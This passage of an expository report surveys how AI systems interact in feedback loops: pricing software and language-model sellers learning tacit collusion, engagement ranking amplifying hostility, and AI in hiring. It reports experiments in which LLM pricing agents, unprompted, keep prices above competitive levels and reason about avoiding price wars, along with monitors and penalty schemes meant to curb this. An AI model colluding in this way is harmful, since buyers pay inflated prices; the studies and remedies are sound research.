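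The main theorem gives a sufficient condition for all final prices to be above the Nash price. It assumes identical firms, linear demand that depends more on a firm's own price than on its rivals' prices, independent early experiments, and long periods of both experimenting and adjusting. The condition is that every firm's average early price is above its best reply to the others' average, or that every firm's is below it. Average early prices of $2.60 and $3.00 meet this condition because the best replies are $2.50 and $2.43, so both firms would cut their prices. Averages of $2.00 and $3.00 do not, because one firm would raise its price while the other cut. The condition is not necessary, and in the paper's calculations high prices also arose somewhat outside it. If early prices cluster within a common band, as they might when firms look at the same market, the chance of meeting the condition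 is at least one in four for any number of firms, and at least 42 per cent for the two firms here.

A second theorem gives the size of the effect when all firms start from the same average price, experiment only slightly and adjust for a very long time. If they start below $2.40 or above $3.00, they end at $3.00, and if they start in between, they stay where they are. From $2.70, for example, both begin to cut, but because they cut together, demand looks less sensitive to price until $2.70 looks like the best price.

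Baek and colleagues tested this in a less tidy market by simulating apartment rents in central Boston. They used 801 representative apartments, each run as a separate firm, and 920 representative households with varied incomes and tastes. They set the landlords' costs so that actual rents were the Nash equilibrium, which put the joint monopoly rents roughly 25 per cent higher. The landlords experimented for 50 periods, then adjusted rents for 450. The median rent ended above the actual one for most starting points between 80 and 130 per cent of actual rents. The increase was smallest when the experiments centred on actual rents and grew as the centre moved away in either direction. In a separate test of timing, rents were already above actual rents after five periods of adjustment. The simulation shows that the mechanism works with hundreds of unequal sellers and a more realistic demand curve,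 but it can't show whether Boston's rents are too high, because it defines actual rents as competitive.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) identifies two weak points in this mechanism. First, it depends on firms ceasing to experiment. If each firm keeps making independent random price changes that never shrink, these eventually outweigh the shared movements and prices converge to the Nash level. If firms experiment less, prices can end almost anywhere between competitive and collusive, depending on chance. Second, a firm that includes its rivals' prices in its model learns the true slope and earns more than a firm that leaves them out. Every seller therefore has a reason to include them, and if all do, prices become competitive. This second objection is strong where rivals' prices are public, as they are at petrol stations and on most websites, but weaker where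 they are private, as with the rents that landlords actually agree with tenants.

### Learned rewards and punishments

Software that does track rivals' prices can raise prices in a different way. Suppose two firms can charge only $3.00 or $2.40, and both charge $3.00, earning $18.00 a day each. A firm that cuts to $2.40 earns $0.72 more that day. If its rival responds by charging $2.40 from then on, the firm earns $0.72 less than the original $18.00 on every later day. The cut is worthwhile only if the firm values tomorrow's profit less than half as much as today's. The firms can keep prices at $3.00 without communicating, but each must expect the other to retaliate against a cut.

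Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues first showed convincingly that software could learn to collude, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries prices at random and gradually builds a table of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Two such programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. When the experimenters forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price over several periods.

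Critics doubted that this would matter in practice, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and competitors can exploit it once it is in use. Baek and colleagues add that the high prices appear only when the program's memory, weight on future profits and rate of experimentation are carefully chosen.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training because they have already learned a good deal about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The Nash price there is about $1.47 and the joint monopoly price about $1.92. In each of 300 periods, each model set a price after reading the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers did not give the models the demand formula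 or tell them whether their competitor was a computer, and the models could not communicate. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating or retaliating.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second included the reminder that charging less than the competitor "will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged $1.69 with the second version and were substantially higher with the first, which produced profits close to those of a monopoly. The reminder about lower prices gave the models no new information, since models given the first version could also state this when asked.

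Their notes suggest a reason, since models with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period and replaced a model's notes with a warning against price wars. The model then chose substantially higher prices. The researchers also told models that profit now is better than profit later, which should have given them less reason to avoid retaliation. Prices did not fall (they averaged $1.685), and the models wrote about price wars more than before. A regulator who wanted to prescribe safe wording would have trouble predicting its effect.

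Other models, including newer ones, behave in broadly the same way, but to different degrees. When Fish and colleagues repeated the first version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72. Garra (2026) repeated both versions with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the first version, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the Nash price.

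### When sellers differ

Most of these experiments give every seller the same software, goal and information, which seldom happens in real markets. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) varies these conditions one at a time, using a DeepSeek reasoning model in the same market. It starts from the theory that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. If a rival notices a price cut with probability *m*, the firm in the example above will hold the high price only if it values tomorrow's profit at no less than 1/(1 + *m*) of today's. That is one half when the rival always notices and four-fifths when it notices a quarter of the time. Impatience and poor information should therefore both make high prices harder to sustain.

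The experimental results were consistent with this. The table shows the average price in ten runs of each market and two measures of its excess over the Nash price. The first follows Keppo and colleagues, who compare every market with $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The second uses the Nash price for the number of sellers in each market, because the Nash price falls as sellers join. The same demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five.

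| Sellers | Average price | Above two-seller Nash price | Above Nash price for that number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | $1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 10% |
| One sees rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% | 7% |
| One large model, one small | $1.78 | 21% | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | 8% |
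| Three patient models | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient models | $1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| Five patient models | $1.51 | 3% | 15% |

Differences in patience or data cut the excess by more than half. A difference in size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers reduced the excess less than the paper's figures suggest. Three sellers reached $2.00, the joint monopoly price for three. Five sellers were still well above the competitive price for five, although their prices had not settled after 1,000 periods.

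Sellers may also use models from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in markets of four sellers in September 2026, using the cheapest current models from four providers. The Nash price was $1.33 and the monopoly price $2.05. The second column below shows what share of the gap between Nash and monopoly profit the sellers captured, averaged over 20 runs.

| Four sellers | Share of extra profit captured | Average price | Runs ending near Nash |
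|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 0 |
| All Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 0 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 10 |
| All GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 5 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 10 |

Mixing different models among the sellers did not reliably protect buyers. Across all the markets, mixed ones were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, and the most profitable market was mixed, though the market with one seller of each model came close to the competitive price. Results depended heavily on the sellers' opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, prices fell for about 30 periods, and then both models almost stopped reacting. Markets with Gemini therefore tended to settle at high prices, unless enough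 of the other sellers pulled the price down first.

Sellers can harm buyers without gaining from it, as the GPT sellers did. Their prices drifted above even the monopoly price and never settled, so buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged, while the sellers earned less than they would have in ordinary competition. Lee ran each market only 20 times, and most of the individual effects of mixing are too uncertain to rely on. The ranking of companies will also change with their next models.

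The same language model can set high or low prices depending on what it sees and how often it chooses them. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what a model saw before it set a price. When it competed against a copy of itself and saw a full record of past prices, including its rival's, it kept prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the record with a summary removed about half of the excess over the Nash price. When the researchers made both changes and had the model choose a range of prices only once every 50 periods, prices ended close to the Nash price. In a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer, buyers kept 15 per cent of the total gains from trade when the model saw the full record, and 95 per cent under an arrangement much like the last one.

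Hiding prices did less to keep prices down when the two sellers used different arrangements. In one run, a seller that could not see its rival's prices still followed them upwards because it kept making sales at high prices. The price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, compared with about 0.13 or less under competition and a maximum of 0.36. A single run shows only that this outcome is possible.

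High prices seem to last best where sellers are few and patient, see one another's prices and stop experimenting once profits look good. They tend to collapse when one seller is impatient, cannot tell whether others have cut prices, or keeps experimenting. Older learning programs often keep experimenting. When Bichler and colleagues let seven of them compete in pairs in the market where the cheapest seller makes every sale, most pairs ended at competitive prices, though some took millions of periods.

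### Petrol stations and apartments

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because firms seldom reveal what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and the researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how fast it responded to a rival. In places with two competing stations, profit margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose when both did. In the 2020 version of the paper, that rise was 28 per cent, and the average rise for adopting stations with any local competitor was 9 per cent. Margins did not rise at adopting stations without a local competitor.

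If the software had only predicted demand better, a station on its own should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that margins rose because of the interaction between programs. In the 2020 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. However, the study cannot show what the programs were doing, and it would miss any station whose pricing habits changed too little to detect.

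American apartments are a harder case because the landlords' software may use shared data. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Calder-Wang and Kim found that buildings with pricing software raised rents faster in good times and cut them faster in bad times. A well-informed landlord would do the same without coordination. But the rents fitted a model in which landlords took one another's profits into account better than one in which each landlord maximised only its own. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. This estimate depends on their model of what tenants want and what apartments cost to run, because nobody can observe the rents that landlords would have charged without the software.

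### RealPage

The best-known supplier of such software is RealPage, a company in Texas that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about the rents and lease terms they had agreed with tenants, and that its software used this information to recommend rents to all of them.

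In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement in which RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' private data when it calculates rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if they are at least a year old, and may not use them to estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, stop collecting private data through market surveys, accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the case against the landlords.

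In October 2026 a federal court approved settlements worth about $360 million in separate lawsuits brought by renters, again without any finding of liability. The size of the payments suggests that the defendants took the risk of losing seriously, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial. The settlements do not establish whether the landlords colluded or how much they raised rents.

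Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the department's focus on information sharing. The support is indirect, because their experiment hid the rival's prices from only one seller, whereas the settlement applies to every landlord who uses the software. Bichler and colleagues ran experiments that match the settlement more closely, because they hid prices from both sellers, and prices fell in those too.

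### Why an intermediary is easier to sue

American antitrust law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, but not high prices as such. A petrol station owner who decides to match the price on a competitor's sign has broken no law. To win a case over pricing software, a plaintiff usually has to show that the competitors agreed on something.

Using a common intermediary creates evidence of this kind. Each landlord signs a contract with the same company, gives it data that the landlord would normally keep from competitors, and may know that those competitors are doing the same. A court can treat these dealings as parts of one agreement centred on the software company, even if the landlords never spoke to each other. One American law firm, quoted by Fish and colleagues, warns clients against adopting software "with the understanding that others in the industry are using it" and that it will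 help to stabilise prices. A settlement with the software company can also change the behaviour of hundreds of landlords at once.

Independent programs give a court much less evidence of an agreement. In the experiments with language models, the sellers exchanged nothing but prices that any customer could see, and nobody told them to cooperate. The firms in Baek and colleagues' model do not even observe one another. The buyer still pays $3.00 instead of $2.40, but there is no agreement to find, and each firm can truthfully describe its program as an ordinary attempt to estimate demand.

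Deciding whom to blame would also be hard. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers did most to keep prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which priced a few cents below them. A law would have to target either the seller that led prices upwards but gained little or the one that gained most but had only followed.

Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A firm may therefore need to understand its pricing software to convince the department that it takes the law seriously. That requirement alone does not mean that two firms using independent programs have made an agreement.

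### Remedies for pricing agents

The simplest remedy is to tell the software not to collude, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction affected their sellers. In Garra's experiments, a warning lowered prices, but not to the Nash level. *Institutional AI* reports no reliable improvement from a written prohibition in markets where two firms choose how much of two products to make and tend to divide the products between them.

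The same paper tests a stronger system called a governance graph, a public set of rules that defines a firm's possible statuses, such as in good standing or under sanction, the evidence that moves it between them, the penalties that follow and how it can recover its standing. A separate program monitors the market, applies the rules and keeps a permanent record. In 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in half of the runs without governance and about 6 per cent of those with the graph. The simulated firms could not leave the market or dispute a penalty. A real system would need someone with the authority to impose penalties and a reliable way to tell collusion from price rises caused by higher costs.

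Garra obtained a similar result by changing what the sellers earned. Every period, the experiment deducted the damages that a seller could expect to pay for overcharging, given its chance of being caught. Prices fell close to the Nash level, and the two versions of the instructions no longer produced significantly different prices. The example with two firms shows why damages can deter overcharging. At $3.00 each firm sells six units a day and overcharges by $0.60 on each, or $3.60 in total, yet it earns only $0.72 more than at the Nash price. If it had to pay back three times the overcharge, as American law allows in private antitrust cases, a 7 per cent chance of having to pay would make the high price unprofitable. A fixed fine lacks this advantage because it does not grow with the overcharge. But courts award damages only when someone has broken the law, so this remedy is not available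 against independent programs that have no agreement.

Adding a competitor avoids that difficulty. In Garra's third test, an extra seller that set prices at random lowered the other sellers' prices more than either of the other remedies did, to below the relevant Nash level. A marketplace might get a similar effect by making it easier for new sellers to enter, although few real sellers would price at random.

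Testing pricing software before firms use it would help only if the tests resembled the market. Bichler and colleagues argue that a regulator should examine the whole system, including what data the model receives, how often it sets prices and which competitors it competes against, because the same model can pass in one setup and fail in another. Lee's results suggest testing the model in mixed markets as well as against copies of itself.

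Deciding what data sellers should see is harder, because the two main mechanisms call for opposite treatment. Hiding rivals' prices makes it harder for sellers to retaliate against one another, but sellers that overcharge because they leave rivals out of their estimates should see and use those prices. A landlord whose software now learns only from its own building's history complies with the RealPage settlement, but is also the kind of seller that Baek and colleagues describe. Wu and Zeevi's results suggest that landlords could reduce the risk of overcharging without sharing data if each one's software kept making small, independent random changes to its rents. The software would then learn how tenants respond to its own prices, but the landlord would lose some profit for as long as the changes continued.

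## How platforms, users and AI systems reshape one another's behaviour

Pricing programs that ignore their rivals go wrong because they learn from sales figures that their own price changes helped to produce. Any system that acts on its predictions of what people will do has a similar problem. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Companies usually respond by collecting new data and retraining the model, but using the retrained model changes people's behaviour again.

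### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a biased coin. The same arithmetic applies to a platform that predicts who will click on political posts and shows more of them to the people it expects to click. Suppose that, if left alone, 70 per cent of a keen group and 30 per cent of an equally large reluctant group would click. Suppose also that people get used to what they see, so a group's true click rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points by which the prediction is above 50 per cent, and falls by 2 points for every 10 points by which it is below.

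The first model predicts 70 per cent for the keen group. The platform acts on this, and the true rate rises to 74. The retrained model predicts 74, and acting on that prediction raises the rate to 74.8. The next round raises it to 74.96. Each change is a fifth of the one before, so the loop gain is 0.2 and the process settles at 75 per cent. At this *stable point*, the model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model.

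An *optimal point* is the model with the smallest error after its predictions have influenced people. In this example it predicts 83.3 per cent for the keen group, whose true rate then becomes 76.7 per cent. Exaggerating lowers the average error because it moves people's true rates further from 50 per cent, where behaviour is hardest to predict. The average squared error is 0.1833 at the optimal point and 0.1875 at the stable one. In general, if a group starts μ away from one half and the feedback has strength ε, the stable prediction is μ/(1 − ε) from one half and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε), so the two coincide only when ε is zero.

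A platform that only retrains its model on users' latest behaviour drifts towards a point where retraining no longer changes the model, while one that anticipates its effect on users gains by making them more predictable. Neither platform takes into account whether seeing more political content makes people better off, so the feedback loop can stabilise in a harmful state.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the measure of error is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum, and if people's behaviour does not respond too strongly to changes in the model. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

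### Two platforms that are stable only when apart

Suppose two platforms share many users and creators. After retraining, one extra unit of hostility in either feed leads to 0.6 extra units in the same feed in the next round. It also leads to 0.5 extra units in the other platform's feed, because creators post the same material on both. Each platform would be stable on its own, because one extra unit would shrink to 0.6, then 0.36, and fall below 0.1 after five rounds.

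The two platforms are unstable together. If both feeds start one unit too hostile, each has 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 units of excess hostility in the next round, then 1.21, and more than ten after 25 rounds. If only one feed starts one unit too hostile, its excess falls to 0.6, stays near that level for another round, then climbs and passes 1 in the eighth round. Engineers who watched only the first two rounds would conclude that the problem was under control.

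Either platform could stop the growth by cutting its gain from 0.6 to below 0.375. At 0.3, for instance, the pair's gain falls to about 0.97. But that platform alone would bear the losses, while its competitor would share the benefit. In reality hostility cannot grow forever, since people have limited time and attention, but it could level off far above where it began.

Mathematical work on several predictors at once shows that they can reach a stable state or become unstable. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that when several systems predict the same outcome, cautious updating can lead to a stable and optimal result, while larger updates can produce instability and even chaos. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, show that repeated retraining finds a stable point under fairly mild assumptions. That point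 need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a platform might still gain by using its influence over its own data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a weaker guarantee that covers more cases. If every platform uses a learning method that does about as well over time as the best single model would have done in hindsight, the collection of models they used is stable on average, though the models in use may keep changing.

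### What each side of a social media feed wants

A platform that sells advertising wants people to stay and come back, so it ranks posts by how much engagement it expects them to get. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes Twitter's algorithm of April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. Advertisers want to reach likely buyers at a low price, and mostly do not choose which posts hold those buyers' attention. Creators want an audience, so they make more of whatever the ranking promotes. Users want to be informed or entertained, but they also reply to posts that annoy them, and the algorithm counts those replies as engagement.

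Replies to annoying posts train the next version of the ranking system, which promotes more of these posts, and more creators then imitate them. Hostility can grow this way even if nobody involved wants it. El and Zou's language models became less accurate in much the same way when their only reward was an audience's approval.

### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions", chiefly between friends and family, over material from businesses and the media. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for people's well-being. The Wall Street Journal (2021) later obtained internal documents about the results. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's researchers wrote that the change was making the feed "an angrier place". Publishers and political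 parties had turned towards outrage and sensationalism, which brought them more comments and reactions, and so more reach.

Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* describes a 2019 internal report in which researchers recorded complaints from unnamed parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India that the News Feed change had "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook". Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official in 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content". Junk science and disturbing news spread widely, while BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its articles on animals and self-care.

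Parties and publishers have an interest in blaming a platform for their own conduct, and BuzzFeed's business depended on reaching people through Facebook. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change and attributed political division to older causes. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a later study of American party pages that found a shift in favour of Republican groups from late 2018 but could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm. The complaints are still useful evidence of the mechanism. A party that stayed positive risked losing its audience to one that did not, so all parties could become more negative even though they would have preferred not to.

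Facebook also knew of possible remedies. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted some of them because he feared that people would engage less.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues measured the effect of Twitter's ranking algorithm beyond that of users' own choices of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

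The table shows the average difference between the algorithm's feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings normally vary among the chronological tweets. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Rating | Difference in the algorithm's feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
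| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The algorithm picked angrier and more hostile political tweets than people would have seen in chronological order, and people wanted the algorithm's picks less. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, rated the tweets' content.

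Building feeds from what people say they want would not remove all the hostility. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets might do better.

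The audit captured a single moment and cannot show lasting effects on attitudes, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which Guess and colleagues found that changing people's feeds for up to three months had no significant effect on their general feelings about political opponents. But someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by creators who write for the ranking algorithm, so neither study measures what happens when a ranking changes what everyone posts, the effect Facebook's researchers described.

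### A simulated network

Some of these harms may arise without engagement ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network with 500 users, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a biography based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody.

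Three familiar problems appeared. About 92 per cent of follows stayed within one political camp. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, although the correlation was only 0.11 on average and almost zero in one of the five runs. Larooij and Törnberg attribute all three to a feedback loop between reposting and following. Users repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the accounts they follow determine what they see next.

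Half of each user's feed in the basic network came from strangers, and posts with many reposts were more likely to appear in that half, so their description of the network as free of recommendation algorithms is not quite accurate. One of their six interventions showed strangers' posts in time order instead, so it is the better test of a network without ranking.

| Intervention | Separation of political camps | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
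|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts in time order | Not reduced | Much lower | Larger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Little change | Lower | Little change |
| Favour posts from the opposing camp | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Much smaller |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
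| Hide biographies | Little change | Slightly higher | Little change |

When strangers' posts appeared in time order rather than ranked by reposts, the most popular user had 56 followers instead of 203, so much of the concentration came from the ranking. Users still divided into camps without it, and partisan users' advantage grew, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more. Favouring empathetic posts raised the share of follows between camps only from about 8 to 13 per cent. Larooij and Törnberg made each intervention stronger than would be practical on a real platform, so they regard these gains as upper limits.

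The paper also lists the main objections to its method. Language models are opaque and have their own biases, and simulations built on them are hard to check against real behaviour. The simulated users cannot get bored and leave. A model playing a Republican or a Democrat may also exaggerate, because its training text includes so much about how partisans behave online. The pattern also appeared with models from Meta and DeepSeek, but those models learned from similar text. The results are better evidence that sharing and following can produce these harms than of how much harm they cause on any real platform.

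Researchers now use such simulations mostly to decide what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares several interventions in simulation before human trials, because browser experiments are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict access to their data.

### More applications, more filters

Job applicants and employers both use AI, and each side's use affects the other. Suppose employers interview a fixed number of people, and 8 per cent of applications lead to an interview. Someone who sends 50 applications gets four interviews on average, and someone who uses AI to send 100 gets eight. If everyone sends 100, the rate falls to 4 per cent and they all get four interviews again, while employers have twice as many applications to read. Anyone who went back to sending 50 would get only two interviews. Employers who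 cannot read every application use AI to filter them. Applicants then hear back less often, so they apply to more jobs.

Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring software company Greenhouse, calls this an "AI doom loop". Royle (2026) reports in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform…* that a job on Greenhouse's platform attracts an average of about 254 applicants. Chait says a tool that applies for jobs automatically costs about $20. Fortune (2025) reported that many CVs had become nearly identical because AI tools built them from the job description.

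The best figures on volume come from another software company, Ashby, whose *Recruiter Productivity* (Perry, 2026) analysed 109 million applications made between January 2021 and March 2026. Applications per hire rose from 121 in early 2021 to a peak of 319 at the end of 2024, then fell to 291. The share of applications that led to an interview fell from 7 or 8 per cent to between 3.6 and 4.7 per cent, close to the rate in the invented example. Students report a similar rise in applications. CWU Career Services' *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) gives 23 applications per full-time job for the class of 2026, up from 11 for the class of 2023.

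The rise in job applications is only partly due to AI. Technology companies were also advertising fewer jobs, which meant more applicants for each one. According to Ashby's *EMEA Recruiter Productivity*, applications per hire in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose sharply from 2022 into 2023, when AI writing tools were only beginning to spread.

The effects on hiring are mixed. Perry found that the average recruiter made 7.3 hires a quarter in early 2026, up from 4.5 in early 2023, and that people who reached an interview were more likely to get an offer than in 2021. The time needed to make a first hire had been steady since 2023. But in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026), an executive at the job site Indeed says that filling a vacancy takes almost 25 per cent longer than before the pandemic. Both can be true because the comparisons start from different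 dates. Walker also cites surveys by Greenhouse in which 46 per cent of candidates had lost some faith in the process, and only 21 per cent of recruiters were very confident that their systems did not reject qualified people. Data on hires cannot show whether the systems do so, because nobody observes how well the rejected applicants would have done.

### What a cover letter used to prove

Employers could once learn about a worker's ability and interest from a tailored application, because tailoring took effort and able, interested workers were more willing to make that effort. Economists call this a *signal*. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied it on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs. Before language models, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30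 to $250. After the models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

In a simulated market where applications carry no information, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These changes have not been observed in a real market.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effects of a tool for writing cover letters that the same site gave some members in April 2023. Access to the tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback by about 5 per cent, although this estimate is fragile. Across the whole market, the link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent, including for letters written without the tool. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, which favours established workers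 over newcomers.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages. This doesn't refute the simulation, which predicts only 1.5 per cent fewer hires and 5 per cent lower wages, and whose main result concerns who gets the jobs. The tool also wrote only about 17 per cent of the letters, whereas the simulation removes the signal altogether. But employers adapted by switching to reputation, and in the simulation they have little other information about ability, because workers' visible records explain only about 3 per cent of the differences in it.

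### Models that choose model-written text

Employers' filters may push applicants to use AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models pairs of texts about the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. People also chose between the same pairs, without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item a model had described.

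| Item | Text by GPT-4: models / people | Text by GPT-3.5: models / people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% / 36% | 66% / 29% |
| Papers | 78% / 61% | 60% / 49% |
| Films | 70% / 58% | 56% / 57% |

If the model-written texts were better, people should have chosen them about as often as the models did. But only 13 people took part, and the models tested are now old. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond to published criticism in *Reply to Yu et al.*, stressing that the human texts were real product descriptions and abstracts, typically written by experts, rather than deliberately weak examples.

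A model might favour its own writing in particular, or the writing of models in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data and found hardly any sign that models favour their own. They chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The data were probably sufficient to detect a preference of 3.4 points or more. An applicant would therefore not need to guess which model an employer uses, since most models would favour text from any good model.

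*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a similar result for CVs: models screening them favoured those they had written themselves over equivalent human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Baronchelli concludes that people may come to need a machine to write for them just to be heard. Each applicant who uses one makes applications more alike and leaves employers with less information for telling applicants apart. If many employers also use the same model, they may all reject the same people, a separate problem that the next section discusses.

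### What slows these loops down

A feedback loop dies out if people respond to a harm by withdrawing from whatever causes it. On social media, such withdrawal has had little effect. Twitter's experiments showed that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed, so the company's measurements gave it a reason to keep the ranking, whatever users said they wanted. Users could switch to the chronological feed, but one person's switch does little to change what creators post. Withdrawal by advertisers has not been much more effective. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest against hate speech, yet its revenue for that quarter was 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, because most of its income came from millions of smaller advertisers.

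Hiring has stronger checks, because bad matches also harm employers. In Greenhouse's surveys, 38 per cent of applicants had abandoned a job application because it involved an AI interview, which gives employers a reason to limit such interviews. More than half of the employers in a later survey had added an interview with a person, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026), although this slows hiring. Applications per hire have fallen since late 2024, which suggests that the loop is no longer growing, at least among Ashby's customers. Direct applications produced 52 per cent of hires in early 2026, up from 38 per cent five years before, while the share from referrals fell, so employers have not retreated to personal contacts.

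Another approach is to require more commitment from applicants again. Greenhouse now lets job seekers mark one application a month, across all the employers on its platform, as their "dream job". Chait says that these candidates are hired at about five times the usual rate. Some of that difference must come from people choosing jobs that suit them, so it overstates the label's effect. Chait also hopes that interviewing every applicant by AI will discourage mass applications, but applicants can automate interviews too. In an earlier Greenhouse survey, 65 per cent of American hiring managers had caught candidates using AI deceptively, for example by reading out scripts it had written or appearing as deepfakes. A monthly limit is harder to evade, but it works only because one company runs the platform for many employers, since a single employer cannot limit how many other jobs its applicants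 apply for.

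## How reliance on the same models makes errors and reactions coincide

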